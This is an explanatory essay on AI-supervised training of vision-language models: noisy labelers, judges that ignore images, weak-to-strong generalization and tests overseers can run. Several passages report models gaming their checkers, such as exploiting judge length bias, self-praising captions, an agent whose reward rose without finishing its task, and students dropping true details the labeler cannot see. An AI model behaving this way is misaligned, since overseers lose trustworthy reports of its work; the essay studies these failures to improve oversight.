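Language habits clearly explain some cases where a model fails to use visual evidence, though not necessarily all. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied ten models with pictures such as a blue banana. Models that answered "yellow" encoded the blue as strongly as models that answered correctly. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the evidence for the correct answer is readable in a model's middle layers but has little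 effect on the output until the last layers.

One reason for caution is that a model cannot always use the information a probe can read from it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) could read parts of the correct solution from models' internal states more accurately than it could predict whether they would answer correctly. Another is that the questions in *Encoded but Unused* concern the colour, material or shape of a named object. Finer detail is probably encoded less well, since according to *VIVAS* (2026) models trained only to produce text tend to discard whatever coarse descriptions don't need. Feedback cannot restore information the encoder never passed on, which fits the small change in the RLAIF-V student's general visual ability.

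### Errors that are not aimed at the checker

The details LLaVA invented came from ordinary training, in which no labeler judged its descriptions. But each round of feedback makes the student more likely to write whatever the labeler accepts.

Other experiments show where that can lead. *CapRL* (2025) reports that caption models trained against AI judges learn to exploit the judges' bias toward long or short answers. In *Vero* (2026), captions began to praise their own completeness, until the developers gave the judge strict instructions to penalize it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent whose rewards came from a vision-language model that sometimes declared the task finished too early. The agent's reward kept rising, but it never completed the task. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), an image generator was trained against its own verifier.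 When people compared its images with those from the original generator, they judged the original more faithful to the prompt in 68% to 74% of the pairs on which they had a preference.

RLAIF-V left the student one such opening, which was to say less. Training ran for only four rounds, and the splitting step leaves out opinions, so self-praise would never have reached the labeler.

### A way to find out whether training worked

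People have listed the objects in many thousands of photographs, and Object HalBench compares models' descriptions with lists of this kind. RLAIF-V's labelers never used these lists, so a fall in hallucination on that test reflects more than the labelers' own judgments. The agent that never finished its task shows the need for a separate check, because its training looked successful when judged by the vision-language model, and only the true reward from the environment revealed the failure.

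The lists cover common objects. To check colours, positions and actions, someone usually has to look at the picture, which is slow but possible for an ordinary photograph.

### How much can a noisy labeler get right?

A labeler can be wrong about many claims and still rank most answers correctly. For example, two answers might make ten claims each, with one false claim in the better answer and three in the worse. The labeler rejects a false claim 80% of the time and a true one 10% of the time, and the verdicts are independent.

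On average it rejects 0.8 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.7 claims in the better answer and 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.1 in the worse one. The full distributions are:

| Claims rejected | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 24.0% |
| 5 or more | 0.7% | 8.7% |

Let $X$ be the number rejected in the better answer and $Y$ the number in the worse one. The labeler ranks the pair correctly when $X<Y$:

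$$P(X<Y)=\sum_k P(X=k)\,P(Y>k)\approx 0.077+0.367+0.250+0.048+0.003\approx 0.75$$

The first term, for instance, is the 7.7% chance of no rejections in the better answer times the 99.6% chance of at least one in the worse. Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the products gives the chance of a tie, about 16%. The remaining 9% are errors. RLAIF-V cannot use tied pairs, and about 89% (0.746 / 0.837) of the untied pairs are ranked correctly.

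The result depends on the labeler's quality. If the labeler rejects only 40% of false claims, close to the rate at which LLaVA rejects claims it invented itself, it ranks 53% of pairs correctly, ties 24% and gets 23% wrong, so it is right on only 69% of the untied pairs.

It also depends on the labeler's errors on different claims being independent. Suppose the student mistakes a dog for a cat and writes that a cat is on the sofa, that the cat is asleep and that the cat has a collar. A labeler will accept all three claims if it makes the same mistake and reject all three if it doesn't. If it still catches the mistake 80% of the time, the share of pairs it ranks wrongly rises from 9% to 15%, even though its accuracy on single claims is unchanged.

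Worse, labeler and student may tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, when they do so separately at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each miss 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues, using one of their methods, measured an average correlation of 0.36 between language models of the same family, which would raise that figure to nearly 10%. Across families the correlation was 0.26, which still gives about 8%. A second labeler from another developer is therefore a weaker safeguard than one whose errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*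 (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These measurements come from text, but nothing suggests that errors would be less correlated between models with similar vision encoders.

A checker can detect some errors without knowing the truth. A labeler that accepts both "the taller man is on the left" and "the taller man is on the right" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to set a minimum on the error that two models share. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

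Independent errors do limited damage over thousands of pairs, because correct pairs outnumber them and the errors push the student in different directions. But poorer sight produces consistent misreadings, which push the student the same way every time.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Even a perfect labeler judges only the claims an answer makes, so a description of a street can pass every check while leaving out a car lying on its side.

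A description can also mislead through its choice of details. Suppose a photograph shows a birthday party, and the description mentions a man with a knife and a crying child beside him but not the cake. Both claims are true, but a reader would get the wrong idea. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content with an implied meaning that is false or unsupported. Splitting the description into separate claims makes such cases harder to catch, because the implication comes from the combination and the labeler sees only one claim at a time.

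Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured this with text. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, then had a language model write new stories with the events in shuffled order. The events stayed the same, but causes and effects changed places. FactScore, a method that checks atomic facts one by one, scored 50.5 at telling the true summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50. The same language model, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when it judged each text as a whole, which is still poor, though no evaluator they tried did better. To address this, they checked the order of events as well as the events themselves.

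Conclusions that rest on several details raise a related difficulty. A model might say that a café has closed for the day because the lights are off, the chairs are on the tables and the street is dark. A labeler can confirm each detail by looking, but it must work out for itself whether together they justify the conclusion. Although this is easy for the café, in harder cases the labeler may confirm every detail and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

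### Why counting rejected claims rewards saying less

In RLAIF-V, a true claim adds nothing to an answer's score and can lower it, because the labeler mistakenly rejects a few true claims. In the worked example, each true claim lowers the score by 0.1 points on average. The better answer, with nine true claims and one false one, has an expected score of −1.7. Dropping five of the true claims and keeping the false one raises the expected score to −1.2. The more often the labeler rejects true claims, the more the student gains by leaving them out.

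Yu and colleagues kept the student from learning simply that shorter answers are better. They discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. This doesn't control for content, because an answer can name fewer things without getting shorter.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that this is what happened. The study compared LLaVA 1.5 7B with the published version trained by RLAIF-V on 500 photographs:

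| Measure | Before training | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Words per description | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| Kinds of object named per description | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Share of the listed objects in the images that descriptions named | 80.5% | 68.4% |
| Share of object mentions that were invented | 14.4% | 3.4% |

The descriptions got slightly longer but named about one fewer kind of object. Based on Lee's other figures, roughly two thirds of the objects that disappeared were invented and one third were actually in the images. A score that combines accuracy with coverage rose from 76.9 to 78.7, but the increase was not statistically significant.

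Lee then tested how much of the improvement the untrained model could match by stopping earlier, since invented objects tend to come late in a description. Stopping it when it had named only as many real objects as the trained model reproduced 61% of the fall in invented mentions, and 58% on a second set of photographs. Matching the two models by length instead reproduced none of the fall, so a comparison at equal length would have missed the effect.

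The rest of the improvement appears to be real. At equal coverage, the trained model's share of invented mentions was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower. On AMBER, where its coverage had hardly fallen, early stopping reproduced only 20% of the gain. However, when Lee made the trained model write more, it mostly repeated objects it had already named and recovered only 2% of the lost coverage. The untrained model's description of the same photograph included nearly half of the objects the trained model missed, so the trained model had stopped mentioning things it could previously report.

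Scoring by the share of claims rejected would remove the penalty for true claims but reward padding with safe ones, and it did worse in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Studies of text models have found both problems. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models penalized for errors learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and rewarding them for the number of claims sacrificed some accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that a model rewarded for accuracy and detail added true statements that were barely relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance fixed this, and the model became more accurate and more detailed. But when *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated this type of training on a smaller budget, the gains in accuracy were about a tenth of those published, and detail fell.

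*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has a strong judge compare each caption with a reference caption and check every difference against the picture, so missing facts count against a caption as well as false ones. The paper warns that models may still hedge or repeat safe details. The method also needs a judge that can notice what is missing, which is harder than answering yes-or-no questions about what is there.

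### Are images special?

Text can also meet all six conditions. FactScore splits text into claims and checks them against a source, much as RLAIF-V does with a picture. Text may even be easier to check, since the models that Lyu and colleagues tested corrected a false statement far more often when given a written description than when given the photograph. Checking can be stricter still for arithmetical claims. *SoK* cites a system that uses a logic solver to test financial claims against company filings, and the system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims.

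A description of an ordinary photograph is easy to check because the labeler has the photograph, and the photograph determines whether the description is true. A summary can be checked against its source document in the same way. A biography written from memory is harder to check because the checker must first find sources, the sources may be wrong, and a claim that none of them mentions may still be true.

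People cannot check every claim about an image by looking at it. "This retina belongs to a woman" is a claim about the patient, and an ophthalmologist who has only the photograph cannot see whether it is true, even if it is turned into a simple yes/no question.

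## Do AI checkers actually look at the image?

A labeler may not use the photograph it is given. When asked whether a clock reads around 11:20, it could answer "yes" because 11:20 is a plausible time. If most of the student's claims are true, such answers would often be right. But training on them would reward the student for writing descriptions that sound likely, and this habit is one cause of hallucination.

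### Reward models that learn from the wording

Some developers train a separate reward model instead of asking an existing vision-language model questions. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reward models need the image. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained each on one of three collections of preference pairs: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They then removed the images from training, testing, or both.

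When the training and test pairs came from the same collection and included images, the reward models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when Li's team removed the images from both training and testing, by 1.4 points when they did so only in training, and by 2.8 points when they did so only in testing.

A reward model that never receives an image can only recognize preferred answers from the text. The worse answers in POVID, for example, are good answers with hallucinations inserted, often descriptive details that have nothing to do with the question. A model can learn to penalize such details without knowing whether they are true. Length is not the only clue, since the text-only models remained accurate after answer lengths were balanced.

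These clues don't carry over to other data. The ordinary reward models averaged 68.1% accuracy on collections they had not trained on, and in one case a model trained on POVID scored 47.8%, which is worse than guessing. The ordinary models were also 39.5 points less accurate on the unfamiliar pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong may be harder, but a gap that large suggests that the ordinary models relied heavily on the text.

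Li and colleagues correct for this by training a text-only copy alongside the main model. Each training pair receives the weight

$$w=\frac{\ell_{\text{text}}}{\ell_{\text{text}}+\ell_{\text{main}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{text}}$ and $\ell_{\text{main}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only copy has a loss of 1.2 and the main model 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.8. If the losses are the other way round, it gets 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the wording alone doesn't settle. Average accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones slipped to 90.2%.

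The correction also improved answer selection. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills. The score fell to 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the best of 64 answers to each question, but rose to 44.5 with the corrected reward model.

RLAIF-V is less exposed to this problem, because both answers in a pair come from the same student and the labeler did not learn its judgements from preference pairs.

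### What sways a judge that reads whole answers

Judges without such training can also neglect the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. LLaVA-1.6-34B, which is RLAIF-V's larger labeler under another name, agreed with them slightly more often without the image (60.0%) than with it (59.0%). None of the six judges in this comparison gained five points or more from having the image.

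The judges tended to prefer the more informative answer. If a question asks for a park's name and the photograph doesn't show it, a judge may choose an answer that invents a name over one that says the name isn't shown, even though the same model gives the second answer when asked the question directly. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one.

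People preferred the more informative answer in about two thirds of the pairs, so a judge could do fairly well on this benchmark by always choosing that answer without looking at the image. A small loss of accuracy when the image is removed doesn't prove that a judge ignores it, because the image adds little when the wording already points to the right answer. The image did help more on the pairs where the wording was misleading.

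Better sight would fix only some of these errors. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, took correct answers, changed a visual detail in each, and asked AI judges to compare the two versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases. It also got the detail wrong when asked about it directly in 14.0% of all cases, but in the other 16.4% it got the detail right and still misjudged the answers. Training another judge on altered answers of this kind lowered its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

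Newer judges are susceptible too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and one proposed answer, with or without a supporting explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain one. They also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so the explanations mainly made them more lenient. GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7%.

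GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers in this test, and when judging them it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any judge. One possible explanation is that a model that misreads an image once tends to misread it again.

Even so, these judges did use the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one, the judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

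### Does the image help a model choose among its own answers?

*Aha Moment Revisited* makes the stronger claim that a model checks its own work better without the image. The experiments used small models of two to seven billion parameters, most trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps. Each model wrote four or eight solutions to a problem. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. In self-verification, the model reads all its solutions and picks one, with or without the image.

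The tests were GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and MathVista, a broader set of mathematical questions about pictures. The paper's own tables do not support the claim as a general one:

| Test | Solutions to choose from | Models better with the image | Models better without it | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GeoQA | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MathVista | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
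| MathVista | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Across the 21 comparisons, scores were higher with the image in ten, lower in ten and tied in one, and the average difference is less than a tenth of a point. Some individual differences are large. With four GeoQA solutions, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 31.6% without the image and 27.5% with it. With four MathVista solutions, VLAA-Thinker-7B scored 58.2% without the image and 65.5% with it. Other differences are tiny. A gap of 0.7 points on GeoQA, for example, is about five of its 754 problems.

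The image neither reliably helped nor reliably hurt these models, which is a weakness in a checker of visual problems. The paper's other main result is better supported, since majority voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of the 21 comparisons. VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2% on GeoQA when it gave one answer, and much less when it chose among four. The paper attributes the drop to the model's tendency to solve the problem again when told to choose.

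### When verification does improve answers

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *When to Rethink* (October 2026). They had Qwen2.5-VL models with three and seven billion parameters answer questions about photographs, science diagrams and tables. A separate judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and replied yes or no. After a "no", the first model tried again. Accuracy rose on all three tests, and larger judges, up to 38 billion parameters, generally raised it more.

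Self-checking also worked. Across five tests, the 3B model averaged 55.1% when it answered once, 55.9% with majority voting and 57.5% when it checked its own answers. The order was the same for two other models, and self-checking beat voting by 2.2 to 2.4 points.

The gains depended on how Zhu and colleagues asked the model to check answers. On photographs, changing only the wording of the checking instruction varied the 3B model's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.4%. Having the model write its own checking questions didn't help, and accuracy fell slightly as the number of questions rose from one to three. The best results came from training the model to judge answers from five angles and averaging its verdicts, but that training required questions with known correct answers.

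The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Whether a table lists 42 in a certain cell is a yes-or-no question about something visible. A geometry solution may describe the diagram correctly but contain an algebra mistake, which looking at the diagram won't reveal. A judge comparing four such solutions also has a lot of text to read, and each solution already describes the figure.

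The procedures also differ. After a "no" in Zhu's experiments, the model can produce a better answer than any it has given so far, whereas a model that picks among finished solutions cannot answer correctly if all of them are wrong. Zhu and colleagues also reported no test without the image in their main experiments. Their results show that verification can be useful, but a stronger judge may have helped partly because it is better at identifying plausible answers.

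There is more direct evidence that separating looking from judging helps. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) showed six models pictures of odd scenes, each with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on questions about the pictures when it received picture and sentence together, but 84.2% when it first described the picture without seeing the sentence and then weighed its description against the sentence.

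That is an extreme case. One Qwen3 model did worse with the two-step method (68.0% against 77.8%). When a different model wrote the false sentences for a smaller set of pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% even when it received everything at once. Still, RLAIF-V's practice of asking about one claim at a time seems sensible, because the labeler doesn't see the rest of a persuasive answer.

### How well do leading models judge images in late 2026?

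In February 2025, the best judges tested in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reached 72% accuracy. On the benchmark's successor, the strongest model reached 75% to 80%, while people scored more than 90%.

Recent models are much better than that on specific questions. *KnowVis* (November 2026) uses checklists to assess computer-generated pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5 each agreed with human annotators on more than 91% of individual checklist questions. Agreement on whether a picture passed overall, which combines several answers, was 83% to 85% in the repeat run and with the alternative judges.

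*GenOlympiad* (October 2026) reports 95.3% agreement with people on 365 questions about generated images. For 117 of these questions, the procedure requires the model to ground its answer in evidence from the image. The model agreed with people on 68.4% of those 117 when it answered directly, and on 91.5% when it had to ground its answer first. So even a good model may not look carefully unless the procedure requires it.

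Other tasks remain difficult. In *Modality Maturity Index* (August 2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 66.5% of 415 image outputs. In a small sample of outputs that the judge passed but people failed, most were image or video edits that did not stay true to the original. Judging an edit requires comparing two pictures, which is harder than finding one detail in one picture.

Even high agreement with people doesn't show that a model has looked at the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images.

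Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without receiving any X-rays. It did this by using patterns in the questions. A developer who saw only the score might have thought the model had superhuman perception.

### What should an overseer test first?

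The simplest test is to remove the image and see whether the model's verdicts change. The overseer should not tell the model that the image is missing, because doing so would make the test underestimate how much the model can do from text. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it to guess without an image than when they let it assume there was one.

Replacing the image with a different one is more informative than blanking it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tried both on nine judges. The four proprietary models changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was replaced with a different one. A judge may therefore respond more to a missing picture than to what a picture shows.

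A verdict can also change simply because the judge is unstable. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that irrelevant images make judges' labels less stable without adding useful information. In *KnowVis*, one judge's chance-corrected agreement with people fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when it was rerun with the same settings. An overseer needs to know how often verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed.

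Khanbayov and Kurban build this into their main measure. They give the judge a piece of reasoning with one false visual detail, then edit the image so that the detail becomes true. For example, they change the height of a bar in a chart. As a control, they re-encode the original image without changing its content. The score is

$$G=P(\text{verdict changes after the edit})-P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

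A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. But a low score can be a false alarm, because the judge may read the original image well and miss the edit. They therefore add a detection test on the unedited image, where the judge scores the correct reasoning and the version with the false detail. Let $D$ be how often it scores the correct one higher, and $N$ how often its verdict changes after re-encoding. Under some simplifying assumptions, the drop in the judge's reading accuracy from the original image to the edited one is

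$$M=D-G-N$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge tested, had the best average scores, with $D=0.87$ and $G=0.70$. Missed edits account for 0.14 of the 0.17 gap between the two scores, and instability for 0.03. Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false detail in one set of science questions but still had $G=0$. An overseer who ran only the editing test would have discarded a judge that was reading the images. That set had only 22 questions, but false alarms occurred in six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset.

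Neither score predicted how well a judge would choose among several answers. On charts, the judges picked a visually wrong answer between 11% and 71% of the time, and some high-scoring judges did worse than some low-scoring ones. Results also varied more between tasks than between judges. After the image tests, an overseer should therefore also test the judge on the kind of image and decision it will face in training, using cases with known answers.

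The editing test requires someone who knows which part of the image to change. Nobody could confidently edit a retinal photograph by hand to make "This retina belongs to a woman" false. But if the patients' files record their sex, an overseer could swap a woman's photograph for a man's and see whether the verdict changes.

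## What happens when the supervisor sees less well than the model it trains?

An overseer can look carefully at an image and still not make out what the model sees. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the first experiment to approach this acuity gap, as a small part of a study of weak-to-strong generalization that dealt mainly with text and chess. The experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The two students had learned from unlabeled images through a method called DINO. One used an older design, ResNet-50, and the other a more capable one, ViT-B/8.

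AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs. Burns and colleagues left each student's vision unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, a single layer that turns the student's internal description of an image into a category. They then tested the students on 10,000 other photographs:

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
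| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor. The student with better sight was the more accurate of the two but recovered a smaller share of what it could have gained. That share, 41.5%, is still far more than the roughly 10% that Burns and colleagues usually recovered in reward modeling, where recovery almost never exceeded 20% even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. They list the difference between their reward modeling results and their better text results as an open question.

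They add two warnings. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human labels might learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included. Their own students had no practice in imitating small models, which may have made the results look too good. The second is that pretraining may have made the abilities needed for present tasks easier to elicit than those needed for future ones. This applies less to the ImageNet test, since the DINO students were pretrained without category labels. But people can still recognize the categories, and people had supplied the correct labels.

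### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 photographs of foxes, calling 70 of them foxes and 30 dogs. If the mistakes are random, nothing in the pictures distinguishes the mislabeled photographs from the rest. A student that already groups foxes together could reproduce the mistakes only by memorizing individual photographs. The simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to call them all foxes, and a student that learns this rule gets all 100 right.

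Now suppose that 30 of the photographs show arctic foxes and the supervisor calls every one of them a dog. Its labels are still 70% correct. But a student that can tell white foxes from red ones can fit these labels perfectly by learning to call the white ones dogs.

Burns and colleagues tested this difference with science questions, using linear classifiers that read a language model's internal features. The weak supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly. The student was little more accurate than these supervisors. When the labels were instead correct answers with some flipped at random to give the same overall accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about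 as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added mistakes, so it had removed the random mistakes and kept the consistent ones.

An extreme version made copying trivial. Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's answer to the end of every question, where the student could read it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Their confidence term hardly helped here. It trains the student towards a mixture of two targets,

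$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label}+\alpha\times\text{student's own best guess},$$

with $\alpha$ rising to 0.75 for the largest student. This had given a PGR of nearly 0.8 on the original questions, but gave about 0.05 when the supervisor's answer was there to copy.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students that learn linearly from their labels. In the simplest case, the student fits the labels as closely as its features allow. The supervisor's error then splits into a part the student can represent, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part it cannot, $e_{\perp}$. Measured as mean squared error,

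$$\text{supervisor's error}=\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student beats its supervisor only if $\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error, 5, yet the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The accuracy of the labels therefore doesn't settle how good the student will be.

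In Burns and colleagues' text experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although the formula might suggest the opposite because more capable students can represent more of those mistakes. However, the students trained for only a short time. With unlimited data, fitting the labels would mean copying the supervisor perfectly. Where the gap in ability was large, students often improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on text tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

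*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the usual explanations for a student's success, along with greater capacity and regularization, which discourages the student from fitting its labels too closely. None of these supplies the correct information where the supervisor is consistently wrong. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The student suppresses much of the supervisor's noise, but the supervisor's blind spots limit how well the student can perform, and the student discards things it could have learned in order to match the supervisor.

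### How a true description can lose

A similar loss can occur when a labeler checks descriptions claim by claim. In the earlier example of noisy checking, the labeler was equally reliable on all true claims. Suppose now that it sees less well than the student, and compare two descriptions of the same photograph.

Answer C makes ten claims, all true. Six describe things the labeler can easily see, such as the colour of a car, and four describe details too fine for it to make out, such as the lettering on a distant sign. Answer D also makes ten claims. Eight are true and describe things the labeler can easily see, and two are false.

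| Claims | Chance of rejection | Expected rejections |
|---|---|---|
| C: six plain true claims | 10% | 0.6 |
| C: four fine true claims | 60% | 2.4 |
| **C in total** | | **3.0** |
| D: eight plain true claims | 10% | 0.8 |
| D: two false claims | 80% | 1.6 |
| **D in total** | | **2.4** |

On average, the labeler rejects more claims in the wholly true answer. If its verdicts are independent, it prefers D in about 53% of cases and C in 24%, and the remaining 23% are ties. RLAIF-V discards ties, so D would be the preferred answer in about 69% of the pairs used for training.

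Collecting more pairs would only teach the student more clearly that it could improve its score by omitting every detail its supervisor cannot see. A model with good sight can probably identify those details easily, since they tend to be small, faint or far away.

C loses on average whenever the labeler rejects more than 45% of the fine claims, since $0.6+4\times0.45=2.4$. A labeler that guessed at random, with even odds, on everything it couldn't make out would reject 50%, so C can lose even when the labeler has no bias against fine detail.

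Many vision-language models tend to answer "yes", so a labeler might instead accept most fine claims. If it rejected only 20% of them, C would average 1.4 rejections and would usually win. But a labeler that can't see the lettering would accept invented lettering just as often. The student would then keep its true details, but training wouldn't discourage it from inventing others. In both cases the labeler's verdict on a fine claim doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

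The labeler could answer "can't tell" when it can't see well enough to judge a claim, and those claims could be left out of the count. C would then expect 0.6 rejections and D 2.4. This requires a labeler that can reliably identify which claims it can't judge. It also leaves the fine claims without any supervision, so their accuracy would depend on how the student generalizes from the plain ones. Burns and colleagues ran a comparable test in chess, training models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On text tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the rest. So letting the labeler answer "can't tell" would remove the pressure to drop fine detail, but might do little to make that detail more accurate.

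### When the images are unfamiliar

A supervisor can also misjudge images because they differ from those it learned on. A radiologist used to one scanner may misread scans from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ImageNet experiment with damaged photographs. The supervisor, AlexNet, had learned from clean photographs and then labeled images from ImageNet-C, which contains the same kinds of photograph with 19 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise.

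With clean photographs, the DINO ResNet-50 student recovered 74% of the performance gap. With damaged ones, it did worse than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 types of corruption when results from two versions of the experiment were averaged. It did worse for six types when Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet unchanged, and for 14 when they retrained its last layer.

Most of the shortfalls below AlexNet were small, but the students scored far lower than they could have with correct labels. Under Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in very poor light, the retrained AlexNet got 4.7% of images right and its student 3.9%. The same student reached 40.1% when trained on correct labels. It was able to classify many of the noisy images, but almost none of that ability showed in its answers after training on AlexNet's labels.

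The low accuracy of the labels doesn't fully explain this. If AlexNet's mistakes had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong categories, each wrong label would have turned up on about 0.1% of the images in a category, and the correct label on nearly 5%. With enough images, a student could have picked out the correct one. More likely, AlexNet repeatedly gave noisy images the same few wrong labels, and the student learned to do so too. *Trust Functions* (2026) also warns that weak labels that are confidently wrong on unfamiliar data can destabilize the student's learning.

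Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN, which uses several weak supervisors and lets the student learn how far to rely on each:

1. Several weak models label the same images. In the main experiments these were three copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting points.
2. The student first trains only on images that all the weak models label alike, and gives each model equal weight.
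3. It then trains on all the images. Training alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights, each time reducing the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted labels.

They tested it on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. AlexNet was again the supervisor, and the student was the more capable DINO ViT-B/8:

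| Images | AlexNet | Student, ordinary weak training | Student, RAVEN with three supervisors | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Average PGR rose from 1.8% to 16.1%, and to 19.3% with five or seven supervisors. Simply averaging three supervisors raised it to 10.4%, more than half of the first increase. The learned weights added most of the rest. They usually favoured the most accurate supervisor, although the student had no correct labels to identify it by.

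RAVEN helped much less with the damaged photographs. It turned most of the losses into gains, but under Gaussian noise the student still reached only 4.9%, and under frost and glass blur it remained worse than AlexNet. Choosing among supervisors is useful when some see better than others, but three copies of AlexNet share the same design and training photographs. If all three miss a detail, the student can't recover it by weighting them differently.

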